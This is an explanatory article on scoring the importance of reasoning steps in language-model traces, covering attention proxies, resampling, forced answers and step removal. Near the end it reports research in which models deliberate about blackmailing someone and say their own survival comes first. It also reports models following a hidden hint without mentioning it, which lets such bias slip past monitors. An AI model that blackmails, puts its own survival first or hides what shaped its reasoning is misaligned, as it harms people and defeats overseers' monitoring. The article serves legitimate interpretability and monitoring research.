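# Attention and activation proxies for important reasoning steps, and the limits of zeroing attention at chosen layers

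## Reasoning traces, attention and activations

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Many current models write a lot of text between the question and their final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and its units, usually sentences, are called reasoning steps.

Not every step affects the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, pruned the traces that five models wrote for mathematics problems. They cut each trace to the shortest opening stretch from which the model could give the right answer, then removed steps from that stretch for as long as the model still answered correctly. On average, 18 to 31 percent of the steps in the stretch remained, depending on the model and the problem set.

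A step's causal importance is how much the answer, or the later reasoning, would change if the step were absent or different. Measuring it requires an experiment with another run, which takes a lot of compute when traces are long. Researchers therefore often rank steps by a proxy, a score that takes less compute than the experiment it replaces. The proxies covered here come from the model's internal computation, and researchers commonly test the ranking by setting attention to zero at a few layers.

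In the invented example used throughout, a model is asked what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost 2 dollars. It writes four reasoning steps and then answers 8.

| Step | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | I should first count how many groups of three there are. | 12 |
| s2 | 12/3 = 4 | 5 |
| s3 | So the cost is 4 x 2 = 8. | 10 |
| s4 | Check: 4 groups of 3 make 12 pens, and 4 times 2 dollars is again 8 dollars. | 20 |

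A blank line separates s2 from s3. The counts treat every word, number and sign as one token and ignore the blank line. Real tokenizers split text somewhat differently. The number 8 occurs twice in the trace, once where the model works it out and once where it checks.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector. The running total at a token is the residual stream. In the 32-layer model used in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), it consists of 4,096 numbers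 at every token. "Activations" is the general word for such intermediate numbers, and "hidden state" usually means the residual stream at some layer.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at a token into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. So the 8 that ends the sum in s3 comes from the vector at the equals sign just before it.

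The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so it seems the natural place to look for dependence between steps. When the model writes the 4 in s3, any information it uses from other tokens must have come through attention, either from s2 or from the numbers in the question.

An attention block consists of several heads working side by side. Each head has four matrices of its own. At token $i$ the head multiplies the residual stream by its query matrix to get a query $q_i$. At every token $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ in the same way. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query matches the key:

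$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This operation, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so a token that gives more attention to one place has less for the others. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and its output projection $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

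$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_jW_O$$

The query and key matrices determine where a head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. An attention weight reflects only where the head reads. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, weights alone ignore the size of the vectors they multiply. Any proxy built on raw weights has the same problem. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05 to the residual stream, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one four times as long.

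Each block adds its output, so the final scores are a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block, and one for the original token vector. Removing a head drops its term and also changes the input to later layers, so their terms change too.

Both sums above stop at token $i$ because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. During generation there are no later tokens to attend to, but the restriction matters in training, where the model predicts the next token at every position of a finished text at once. Without the restriction, the model could copy the token it had to predict. Programmers enforce it by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

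This one-way flow means the proxies take little compute. Nothing later can influence the computation at a token, so a researcher can feed a finished trace back to the model in a single pass and recover, up to rounding, the attention weights and activations the model computed while writing it. It also means, as Nikankin and colleagues note, that the activations at a step hold information only from that step and the text before it. That can still be enough to predict whether the step will matter. Small classifiers the researchers trained on these activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with about 80 percent accuracy or more, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

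Because the flow is one-way, earlier steps have more chances to receive attention than later ones, regardless of their importance. In the pens trace, s2, s3, s4 and the answer can all attend to s1, but the only later tokens that can attend to s4 are those in the answer.

### From tokens to steps

A model computes attention and activations for each token, so studying reasoning steps requires a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Nikankin and colleagues split at a blank line, or at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or a new line. Requiring the space keeps the rule from splitting numbers such as 3.5. Their five models averaged between 68 and 191 steps per trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, split only at blank lines, but still counted dozens to over 100 steps when their models ran without a separate thinking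 mode, and hundreds to over 1,000 with it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let the user choose how to divide the text into "units", which may also be parts of the question or of the answer.

The first rule gives the four steps in the table. The blank-line rule gives two steps, of 17 and 30 tokens. The second contains both the multiplication and the check, so a researcher can't tell from any score for that step which of the two mattered.

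Once the boundaries are fixed, pooling shrinks the attention matrix. For one head and a trace of $n$ tokens, the weights form an $n$ by $n$ matrix. Each row is for a token that attends, each column is for a token that receives attention, and every entry above the diagonal is zero. A trace of 10,000 tokens gives 100 million entries per head. Pooling replaces each block of the matrix with a single number. For example, the block in which s3 attends to s2 has 10 rows and 5 columns, so one number replaces 50 weights.

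There are two ordinary ways to do this. Both average over the rows, that is, over the tokens of the later step $t$. For the columns, the tokens of the earlier step $s$, one can take the sum or the mean:

$$P_{\text{sum}}(t,s)=\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{i\in t}\sum_{j\in s}a_{ij},\qquad P_{\text{mean}}(t,s)=\frac{P_{\text{sum}}(t,s)}{|s|}$$

where $|t|$ and $|s|$ are the numbers of tokens in each step. The sum is the share of its attention that an average token of $t$ gives to the whole of $s$. The mean is the share that goes to a typical token of $s$.

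The sum and the mean can rank steps differently. Suppose every token of s3 gives a weight of 0.01 to each token of s1 and 0.02 to each token of s2, with the rest going to the question and to s3 itself. Under the sum, s1 gets 0.12 from its 12 tokens and s2 gets 0.10 from its 5, so s1 ranks higher only because it is longer. Under the mean, s1 gets 0.01 and s2 gets 0.02, so s2 ranks higher. A paper that reports "attention to a step" without saying whether it used the sum or the mean omits a choice that can reverse its ranking.

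Attention also has to be pooled across heads. A model with 48 layers of 40 heads has 1,920 heads, each with its own attention table. Averaging over all of them is simple, but it can hide a head that does something specific. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention on a step and the other 1,919 put 0.01 there, the average is about 0.0105, compared with 0.01 without that head. Selecting heads or layers first is the alternative, but the result then depends on the selection.

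Activations go through a similar reduction. Nikankin and colleagues treat the activations of a step as a block of numbers with three dimensions (tokens, layers and the width of the residual stream) and average over the tokens. For s3, in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the full block holds about 1.3 million numbers and the average about 131,000. Averaging gives steps of different lengths the same shape, but it blurs a change that happens at a single token, such as the token where the result appears.

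### Why researchers want cheap scores

An obvious, low-effort way to find important steps is to read the trace and judge which ones look important. Du and colleagues tested this method against a measure of how much each step changed the model's chance of ending at the answer it had originally given. In one geometry problem, the model twice questioned its own work in very similar words. The first time, that chance did not change; the second time, the model uncovered a sign error and the chance rose from about 52 to about 94 percent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than random guessing but fell far short of the accuracy that measurement noise allowed. Training a model specifically for this task helped considerably on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on those that ended in a right one.

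The reliable alternative is to experiment, usually by resampling. The researcher cuts the trace at a step, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the answers. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), this has become the standard method for questions of this kind.

Sampling these continuations takes a lot of compute. For a trace of 144 sentences, which is well within the averages above, 100 continuations per sentence makes 14,400 continuations. Each one has to run to the end, so it rewrites about half of the trace on average. If the continuations are about as long as the text they replace, the total is about 7,200 traces' worth of new text.

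Fewer continuations would take less compute but give estimates that are too noisy. If the model reaches a given answer half the time, 100 continuations estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 10 continuations, the standard error is almost 16 points, which is larger than the effect of most steps on the answer.

Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per step as a compromise between precision and compute. For the thinking mode, they excluded traces of more than 600 steps, which removed about a fifth of the responses. A 600-step trace would need 30,000 continuations. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 continuations per sentence on 20 traces from each of four models. They also found that a model often restates the content of a removed sentence later in the trace, so removing it permanently can take several rounds of resampling.

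Wei and colleagues use an intermediate method. They delete one unit at a time and measure how probable the original later text remains, without generating new text. The number of passes through the model grows in proportion to the number of units, so the 144-sentence trace needs 144 passes plus one for each unit of the question. A pass over existing text handles all its tokens in parallel, whereas generation needs a new pass for every token, so the saving over resampling is much larger than a comparison of 144 with 14,400 suggests. The results apply to one particular text, not to the range of traces the model might have written.

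A proxy needs one pass for the whole trace. Three are in common use:

- Forward attention is the attention a step receives from the steps after it.
- Answer attention is the attention a step receives from the tokens of the final answer, which *ATTNPO* (2026), for example, averages over the tokens of the step.
- Activation change is how far the model's hidden state moves from before a step to during or after it.

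All three are observations that record what the model computed on a trace without changing the computation. An ablation is an intervention in which the researcher disables part of the computation, reruns the model, and measures what changes. Zero-ablation, the kind relevant here, sets part of the attention computation to zero, often while holding the text of the trace fixed.

In the pens trace, the attention a step receives can differ greatly from its importance to the answer. When the model writes its answer, a head may put most of its attention on the 8 in s4, the most recent copy of the result, so answer attention ranks s4 first. But if a researcher blocks attention to s4, the model can still take the 8 from s3 and answer correctly. The plan in s1 may receive little attention from the answer because the result is available in later steps, yet without the plan to count groups of three,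 the model might have multiplied 12 by 2 and answered 24.

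## Choosing what counts as an important step

Whether a proxy is right depends on how importance is defined. Researchers use at least four definitions, and the most important step in a trace can differ between them. In each, the researcher intervenes by cutting the trace short, having the model rewrite it from some point, or deleting part of it, and then measures the spread of answers, the probability of one particular answer, or the probability of some later text.

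The pens trace shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a researcher stops the trace at each point and measures the chance of the answer 8 in two ways, by demanding an answer immediately and by letting the model continue reasoning. The numbers are invented.

| Point in the trace | Chance of 8 if forced to answer | Chance of 8 if free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before s1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| After s1 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
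| After s2 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| After s3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| After s4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With forced answers, s3 matters most, because the chance of answering 8 rises by 0.39 at that step. But s1 matters most with free continuation, with a rise of 0.20. Once the model has written the plan to count groups of three, it nearly always gets the rest right.

### Forcing an early answer

Earlier studies often estimated a step's importance by interrupting the model. Researchers cut the trace just before the step, appended a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded what the model wrote next. They then did the same just after the step and compared the two sets of answers.

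Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested this method alongside a newer one. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers, and ten competition problems from the MATH dataset. They chose problems the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, because no single step can make much difference when the model always succeeds or always fails. For each problem they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. A language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing, or expressing doubt.

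At each sentence they forced an answer 100 times. If $F_i$ is the forced answer after sentence $i$, the forced-answer importance of that sentence compares two distributions:

$$\text{importance}_{\text{forced}}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(F_{i-1})\,\|\,p(F_i)\big]$$

The symbol $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

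$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

For every possible answer $a$, one multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities by $p(a)$, then adds up the results. The sum is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the pens trace, if 24 is the only other answer, the forced-answer importance is 0.006 for s1, 0.13 for s2 and 1.18 for s3.

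The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so swapping the two distributions at s3 gives 0.46 instead of 1.18. It is also infinite if some answer occurs under $p$ but never under $q$. This happens easily with 100 samples, so a researcher has to add a small amount to every count or handle such cases in some other way.

In the 20 traces, sentences that carried out a computation had the highest forced-answer importance. This is unsurprising, since a model that has to answer immediately can only use results it already has, and a plan produces no results until the model carries it out.

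### Resampling with a filter for meaning

Resampling avoids this problem by letting the model continue to a final answer. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept sentence $S_i$, and another 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence $T_i$ instead. They compared the final answers of the two sets to measure what they call resampling importance.

Often, though, the model writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a continuation says little about what would happen without it. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations in which $T_i$ differed in meaning from $S_i$. To judge this, they used a small model that converts a sentence into a vector, and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. They counted a pair as different if its cosine was below 0.8, the median for all such pairs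 in their data. The result is counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with $S_i$ in place, $A'$ is the final answer after a replacement, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from".

The filter can change the score a lot. Suppose half of the replacements for s1 are paraphrases of it, which lead to 8 in 95 percent of cases, and the other half are different sentences, which lead to 8 in 55 percent. Without the filter, the chance of 8 when s1 is replaced is 0.75, as in the table, and the divergence is 0.23. With the filter, the chance is 0.55 and the divergence is 0.69.

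The filter also discards data. If the model writes a paraphrase in 95 of 100 continuations, only five remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. This affects computation steps more than planning steps, because a half-finished calculation leaves the model few other ways to continue.

Writing the replacement by hand saves compute, but the model may not treat the sentence as its own. Macar and colleagues compared handwritten sentences with ones the model had produced at the same point, in scenarios where a model considers blackmailing someone. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences with the same intended meaning changed it much more, in some cases reducing it to zero.

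### Sentence 13

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues analysed, the model reaches an answer of 20 bits in sentence 8 and repeats it in sentence 11. It raises a doubt about leading zeros in sentence 12, and in sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal and working out the number of bits from there. It then computes the decimal value, 419,430, places this between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and arrives at 19 in sentence 41. It spends much of the next 30 sentences trying to explain why its two methods disagree.

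Under resampling, the chance of a correct final answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The researchers list five other sentences that the model wrote at that position. Three led to a wrong answer, including one that began by converting the first digit to 0110, and two led to the right answer. One of those two also proposed converting to decimal first, so it is the kind of near-repetition that the filter is meant to exclude.

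Forced answering misses the turning point at sentence 13. It gives an accuracy of zero there because the only result in the text so far is 20, and the number 19 doesn't appear until 28 sentences later.

The same contrast appeared across the 20 traces. Counterfactual importance was highest for planning sentences and for those that expressed doubt or reconsidered an earlier step, and lower for computation and recalled facts. Resampling with a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems showed the same pattern. Both models are fairly small and all the problems are mathematical, so the ranking of sentence types may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. The two methods disagree for a more general reason, which is that forcing an answer assigns importance to the step that produces a result, while resampling assigns it to the step that made the result likely.

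### Where the answer settles

Forced answers are still useful for finding out when a model has an answer it could give. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence, closed the reasoning, and asked for an answer. They did this with three models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it) on sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science. Their confidence score $p_i$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token when it has to answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence where confidence rises most:

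$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This ratio is evidence that the change is sudden, because every trace has a largest rise, even if confidence climbs gradually. In many traces, the answer is therefore settled in a single step. After that step, confidence stayed closer to its final level than to its level without reasoning, even where the rest of the trace contained doubts about the answer and rechecks of it. The largest rise came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning tokens in gemma and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problem set.

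In some traces, the model had some confidence in a different answer before the boundary, then switched to its final answer. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

The researchers also tested the boundary by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for a hard competition by up to 5. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed the same share after it. When they changed 50 percent of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27 percent of runs for changes before the boundary and 72 percent for changes after it.

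This comparison isn't quite even. When the researchers corrupted the early part, they also cut off everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text in which to recover from an error. When they corrupted the late part, the model still had the intact early part. The later text can also affect the answer, since errors in it changed the answer in 28 percent of runs at 50 percent. The truncation test shows only that the model doesn't need the later steps to give the same answer.

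Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and in which reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. Easier problems may have no boundary to find. They also note that demanding an answer is itself an intervention, because it makes the model commit when it might have kept reasoning.

A trace's outcome can be predictable long before the model can state it. In the pens table, the model reaches 8 in 95 percent of free continuations after s1, but in only 35 percent of forced answers. Du and colleagues used free continuation with Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode and found that in 61 percent of responses, the chance of a correct final answer was above one half from the first step onwards. Such a response may still contain a late commitment boundary if the model will reliably do the necessary work but hasn't done it yet.

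### Removing steps

Nikankin and colleagues instead delete steps from a finished trace to find out how much of it the model needs. They require the remaining steps to meet two conditions.

The remaining steps, $\mathcal T$, must be sufficient. The researchers place them after the problem $x$, add a phrase $\sigma$ that asks for the answer, and sample $K=5$ completions from the model $\phi$. Sufficiency is the share that give the correct answer $a^*$:

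$$\text{Sufficiency}(\mathcal T)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[\phi(x\circ\mathcal T\circ\sigma)=a^*\big]$$

The symbol $\circ$ joins pieces of text, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy, because the single sentence "The answer is 8" would pass. So the steps must also be attainable, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them in response to the problem. The measure uses perplexity (PPL), the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Let $P_{\text{sel}}$, $P_{\text{full}}$ and $P_{\text{direct}}$ be the perplexities, given the problem, of the selected steps, of the full trace and of the correct answer stated immediately. Then

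$$\text{Attainability}=\frac{P_{\text{direct}}-P_{\text{sel}}}{P_{\text{direct}}-P_{\text{full}}}$$

Attainability is 1 if a selection has the same perplexity as the full trace, and 0 if it has the same perplexity as stating the answer immediately. For example, if the perplexity is 1.5 for the full trace, 11.5 for the immediate answer and 2.5 for the selection, attainability is 0.9.

The core subsequence is the shortest selection for which both scores are at least 0.8. For sufficiency, this means at least four of the five sampled answers must be correct. With only five samples, the test is noisy. A selection that leads to the right answer 70 percent of the time still passes 53 percent of the time, and one that leads to it 90 percent of the time fails 8 percent of the time.

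Checking every selection is impractical because a trace of $p$ steps has $2^p$ possible selections. Nikankin and colleagues instead try removing one step at a time, starting with those that look least important, and keep each removal that leaves both scores high enough. They stop when no single further removal works, which doesn't guarantee the shortest selection. Ordering the steps by gradients left the 18 to 31 percent reported earlier. Random order left 22 to 33 percent, and did better than the gradient order in one of the ten combinations of model and problem set. Small cores are therefore not hard to find, and a step outside the core under one ordering might be inside it under another.

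Two preparatory rules also affect which steps can count as important. The researchers use only problems that the model fails in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. They also delete any step that is sufficient alone or states the answer. In the pens trace, they would delete both s3 and s4, since each contains the 8. Suppose s1 alone then gives two correct answers out of five, s2 alone gives three, and the pair gives five. The core would be s1 and s2, and it could not include s3, the most important step under forced answering.

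### Tracking one answer or one later step

The KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without a step doesn't show whether the step leads the model towards the right answer or away from it. It can also be large when the probability of the answer of interest doesn't change. Suppose the model answers 8, 24 and 6 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 without the step, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the step. The divergence is 0.42, though the probability of 8 is the same in both cases.

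Du and colleagues therefore fix one answer and measure the change in its probability. They borrow the term "advantage" from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches the chosen answer when it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$ is added. The chosen answer may be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. A positive difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ means the step made that answer more likely.

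They apply no filter for meaning, and this makes a large difference. Let $r$ be the probability that the model writes a step equivalent to $a$ anyway, and let $Q'$ be the average chance of the chosen answer after the alternatives. Then $V=rQ+(1-r)Q'$, and so

$$A=(1-r)(Q-Q')$$

If the step raises the chance by 0.4 compared with the alternatives, but the model writes it 95 percent of the time, its advantage is only 0.02. Du and colleagues accept this consequence, noting that working out one part of a logical expression may be indispensable to evaluating it and still have zero advantage, because a capable model would have done it anyway. Their threshold for a consequential step was a change of more than 0.1, which about 2 percent of steps passed in Qwen3-1.7B without thinking mode.

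The types of step that passed only partly match Bogdan and colleagues' findings. Expressions of doubt were often consequential in correct responses under both measures. In thinking mode, computation was too, although Bogdan and colleagues had found that it had little counterfactual importance. The studies use different models and measures, and they divide the text differently. Du and colleagues split only at blank lines, so a step they label as computation may contain the plan that led to it.

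*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also tracks the probability of a fixed answer, but it does so by truncating the reasoning trace, and it gives one score for the whole trace. For every $k$, it uses a symmetric variant of the KL divergence to compare the answer's probability after the first $k$ tokens with its probability after the full trace. It then averages the results. A score of zero means that the answer depends only on the question.

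The fixed outcome can also be a later step. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much more often a later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appeared when an earlier sentence was kept than when the model replaced it. In a problem about counting the 4s and 8s in a book's page numbers, the model found a difference of 89 and then wrote that this seemed large. That sentence raised the probability of each of five later checking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32.

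AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, estimates such links without generating new text. It treats the log probability of each later unit $y_t$, averaged over its tokens, as a sum of contributions from the units before it:

$$\log P(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_s\alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbf 1[x_s]+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbf 1[y_\tau]$$

The indicators are 1 if a unit of the question ($x_s$) or of the output ($y_\tau$) is present and 0 if the researcher has deleted it. The coefficients are the importance scores. If the researcher deletes one unit at a time and fits the model without a penalty term, each coefficient is the drop in log probability caused by deleting the corresponding unit. For example, if deleting s2 lowers the average log probability of s3 from −0.2 to −0.9, s2 scores 0.7 for s3.

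A sum of separate contributions can't represent redundancy. If either of two steps is enough to make a later one likely, deleting them one at a time gives both a score near zero. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that deletes some pairs of units. This improved the results slightly, but the fitted model was still a sum of separate contributions.

The evaluation deleted the highest-ranked units and measured how much less probable the later text became. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter model, AttriCoT scored 217. A method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to a sentence scored 182, and asking a language model to rank the units scored at most 154. The test suits AttriCoT because it measures what AttriCoT estimates, the effect of deletion on log probability. A comparison against resampled answers might narrow the gap.

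### Total and direct effects, necessity and sufficiency

Much of the disagreement among the definitions comes from how they treat the text after the step. Under resampling, the model rewrites this text, so the comparison measures the step's total effect, including everything it leads to. AttriCoT, like any method that blocks attention on a fixed trace, leaves the text unchanged. Later steps then still contain whatever the model derived from the deleted step, so only its direct contribution is removed.

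In the base-16 trace, sentence 13 has a large total effect on the answer. Its direct effect is probably close to zero, because the model would likely give the same answer if a researcher deleted the sentence but left the conversion and the result of 19 in place. A small direct effect is therefore not evidence against a large total effect. A step can also have a large direct effect and a small total effect. Deleting a calculation from a fixed trace may make the next line much less probable, but under resampling the model would redo the calculation.

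Another distinction is between sufficiency and necessity. A set of steps is sufficient if the model reaches the answer when given them, and a step is necessary if the model fails without it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines sufficiency for a whole chain of steps and necessity for a single step. Its necessity test replaces the step and lets later steps adapt, so it measures the step's total effect.

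In the pens trace, s3 is sufficient for the answer but not necessary, because s4 repeats the 8. Such redundancy is common enough that deleting one step often changes nothing, so Nikankin and colleagues work with sets of steps. Each step in a core subsequence is necessary given the others in the core, but it may not be necessary in the full trace, where a step left out of the core may contain the same information.

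### Matching the definition to the purpose

Removal and forced answers are the right tests for shortening traces, because the model has to answer from whatever text is left. Counterfactual importance would be a poor guide, because it would keep sentence 13, which a finished trace can probably do without, and give a low rank to the arithmetic that follows. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores steps by their causal contribution to the answer and uses the scores to prune traces for further training, with no loss of performance. To save compute during generation, Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the commitment boundary and stopped the model there. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one setting saved 39 percent of the reasoning tokens and kept 89 percent of the original accuracy, while a more cautious one saved 26 percent and kept 98 percent.

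Explaining why a model made a decision requires measuring a total effect, and therefore resampling. Macar and colleagues tested whether self-preservation was the motive in the blackmail scenarios, where models often wrote that their own survival came first. They used a stricter form of counterfactual importance, which includes only continuations where the content of the sentence never returns. Statements about survival had almost no effect on the decision, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003, while plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Ordinary counterfactual importance had shown little difference between the types of sentence. When a decision is yes or no, the signed change in probability is easier to interpret than a divergence. In the same paper, the researchers used it to show that calling a job applicant overqualified made Qwen3-8B less likely to offer an interview.

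These definitions are harder to apply to monitoring, in which a person or another model reads traces for signs of bad behaviour. Resampling every sentence is too slow to do while a model is running, and some influences don't show up in any single step. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved progressively longer openings of these traces to a prompt without the hint. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. A monitor that read only the highest-ranked steps could miss this kind of bias.

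A step can also be informative without being important. If a model writes that its survival comes first, that statement may have no effect on whether the model blackmails someone, but it would still be useful to a monitor.

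## Scoring steps by the attention later steps give them

Forward attention, the attention a step receives from later steps, is a plausible proxy for the step's importance because a step can affect later tokens only through attention. Bogdan and colleagues began with the hypothesis that important sentences receive more forward attention, but noted that attention weights don't necessarily imply a causal link.

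To compute the score, a researcher runs the model once on the finished trace, pools the weights into a number $P_h(t,s)$ for each head $h$ and each pair of steps, and averages:

$$F(s)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|R(s)|}\sum_{t\in R(s)}P_h(t,s)$$

Here $H$ is the set of heads, and $R(s)$ is the set of readers, the later steps whose attention to $s$ is included in the score. $P_h$ can be $P_{\text{sum}}$ or $P_{\text{mean}}$. Leaving out the factor $1/|R(s)|$ gives the total attention from all readers instead of the average.

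Suppose one head in the pens example divides its attention as follows, and the rest goes to the question and to the attending step itself. The shares are invented.

| | To s1 | To s2 | To s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From s2 | 0.30 | | |
| From s3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| From s4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean over readers | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sum over readers | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The mean ranks the steps in the order s3, s2, s1, while the sum ranks them s2, s1, s3. No step follows s4, so it has no score. A researcher should leave it out of the ranking, since a score of zero would put it last only because of its position.

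Each share is the total attention to all the tokens of a step. Dividing by the number of tokens in s1, s2 and s3 (12, 5 and 10) gives means of 0.0125, 0.06 and 0.04, which puts s2 ahead of s3. The later steps that give the attention also differ in length. Averaging over their tokens instead of over the steps gives s4, with 20 tokens, twice the weight of s3, with 10, and lowers the score of s1 from 0.15 to 0.10.

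Many researchers also set a minimum distance between a step and the later steps whose attention counts toward its score. Tokens tend to attend to whatever came just before them, so attention from the next step is weak evidence of importance. With a minimum distance of two steps, s1 scores 0.075 and s2 scores 0.20, while s3, which had the highest mean, no longer has a score.

The formula averages over heads, but *Attention as a Compass* (2025) takes a maximum. It splits the text into steps at blank lines, sums the attention each step receives from later steps in each head, and keeps the largest sum across all heads and layers. This preserves the signal of a single specialised head, but it also means that a single head determines each step's score, regardless of what that head responds to.

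### The effect of position

Adding up the attention a step receives from all later steps favours early steps, because more steps follow them. The same problem arises in systems that save memory during generation by deleting or compressing the stored keys and values of tokens that have received little attention so far. *ZipCache* (2024) pointed out that accumulated attention favours early tokens and gives low scores to the tokens of the final question. *AhaKV* (2025) proved that if the components of queries and keys are independent random numbers, the total attention a token is expected to receive falls with each later position. It therefore adds up only a fixed number of rows of the attention matrix. *KVpop* (2026) divides each token's total by the number of tokens that can attend to it.

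Dividing by the number of readers removes only part of the bias. Suppose every token in a text of 1,000 tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, so that token $i$ gives each of them $1/i$. The mean attention that token $j$ receives is then

$$\frac{1}{1000-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{1000}\frac1i$$

The average attention weight is 0.0026 for token 100 and 0.0011 for token 900, although the model treats all tokens alike. Token 100 scores higher because some of the tokens attending to it had few others to attend to. The total weights differ even more, at 2.31 and 0.11. Multiplying the weights in each row $i$ by $i$ before averaging would give every token in this example a score of 1. Bogdan and colleagues mention a linear weighting by position as a possible correction but didn't apply one.

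Bogdan and colleagues also describe an effect in the opposite direction. Tokens attend more to nearby text, which favors late sentences because all the sentences after them are close. In a trace of 120 sentences, those after sentence 100 are at most 20 sentences away from it, while those after sentence 20 can be up to 100 away. They see no reason why the two effects should cancel out. Their scores ignore attention from the nearest later sentences, but they say this doesn't fully solve the problem. In exploratory analyses, they found no evidence that position invalidated their results, but they still list it as a confounder.

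Counting attention only from a fixed window of later tokens, such as those 10 to 100 places after a step, makes the distances equal for all steps except those near the end. It also ignores any influence beyond the window. Reporting how well position alone reproduces the ranking is useful whichever correction a researcher uses.

### Attention sinks

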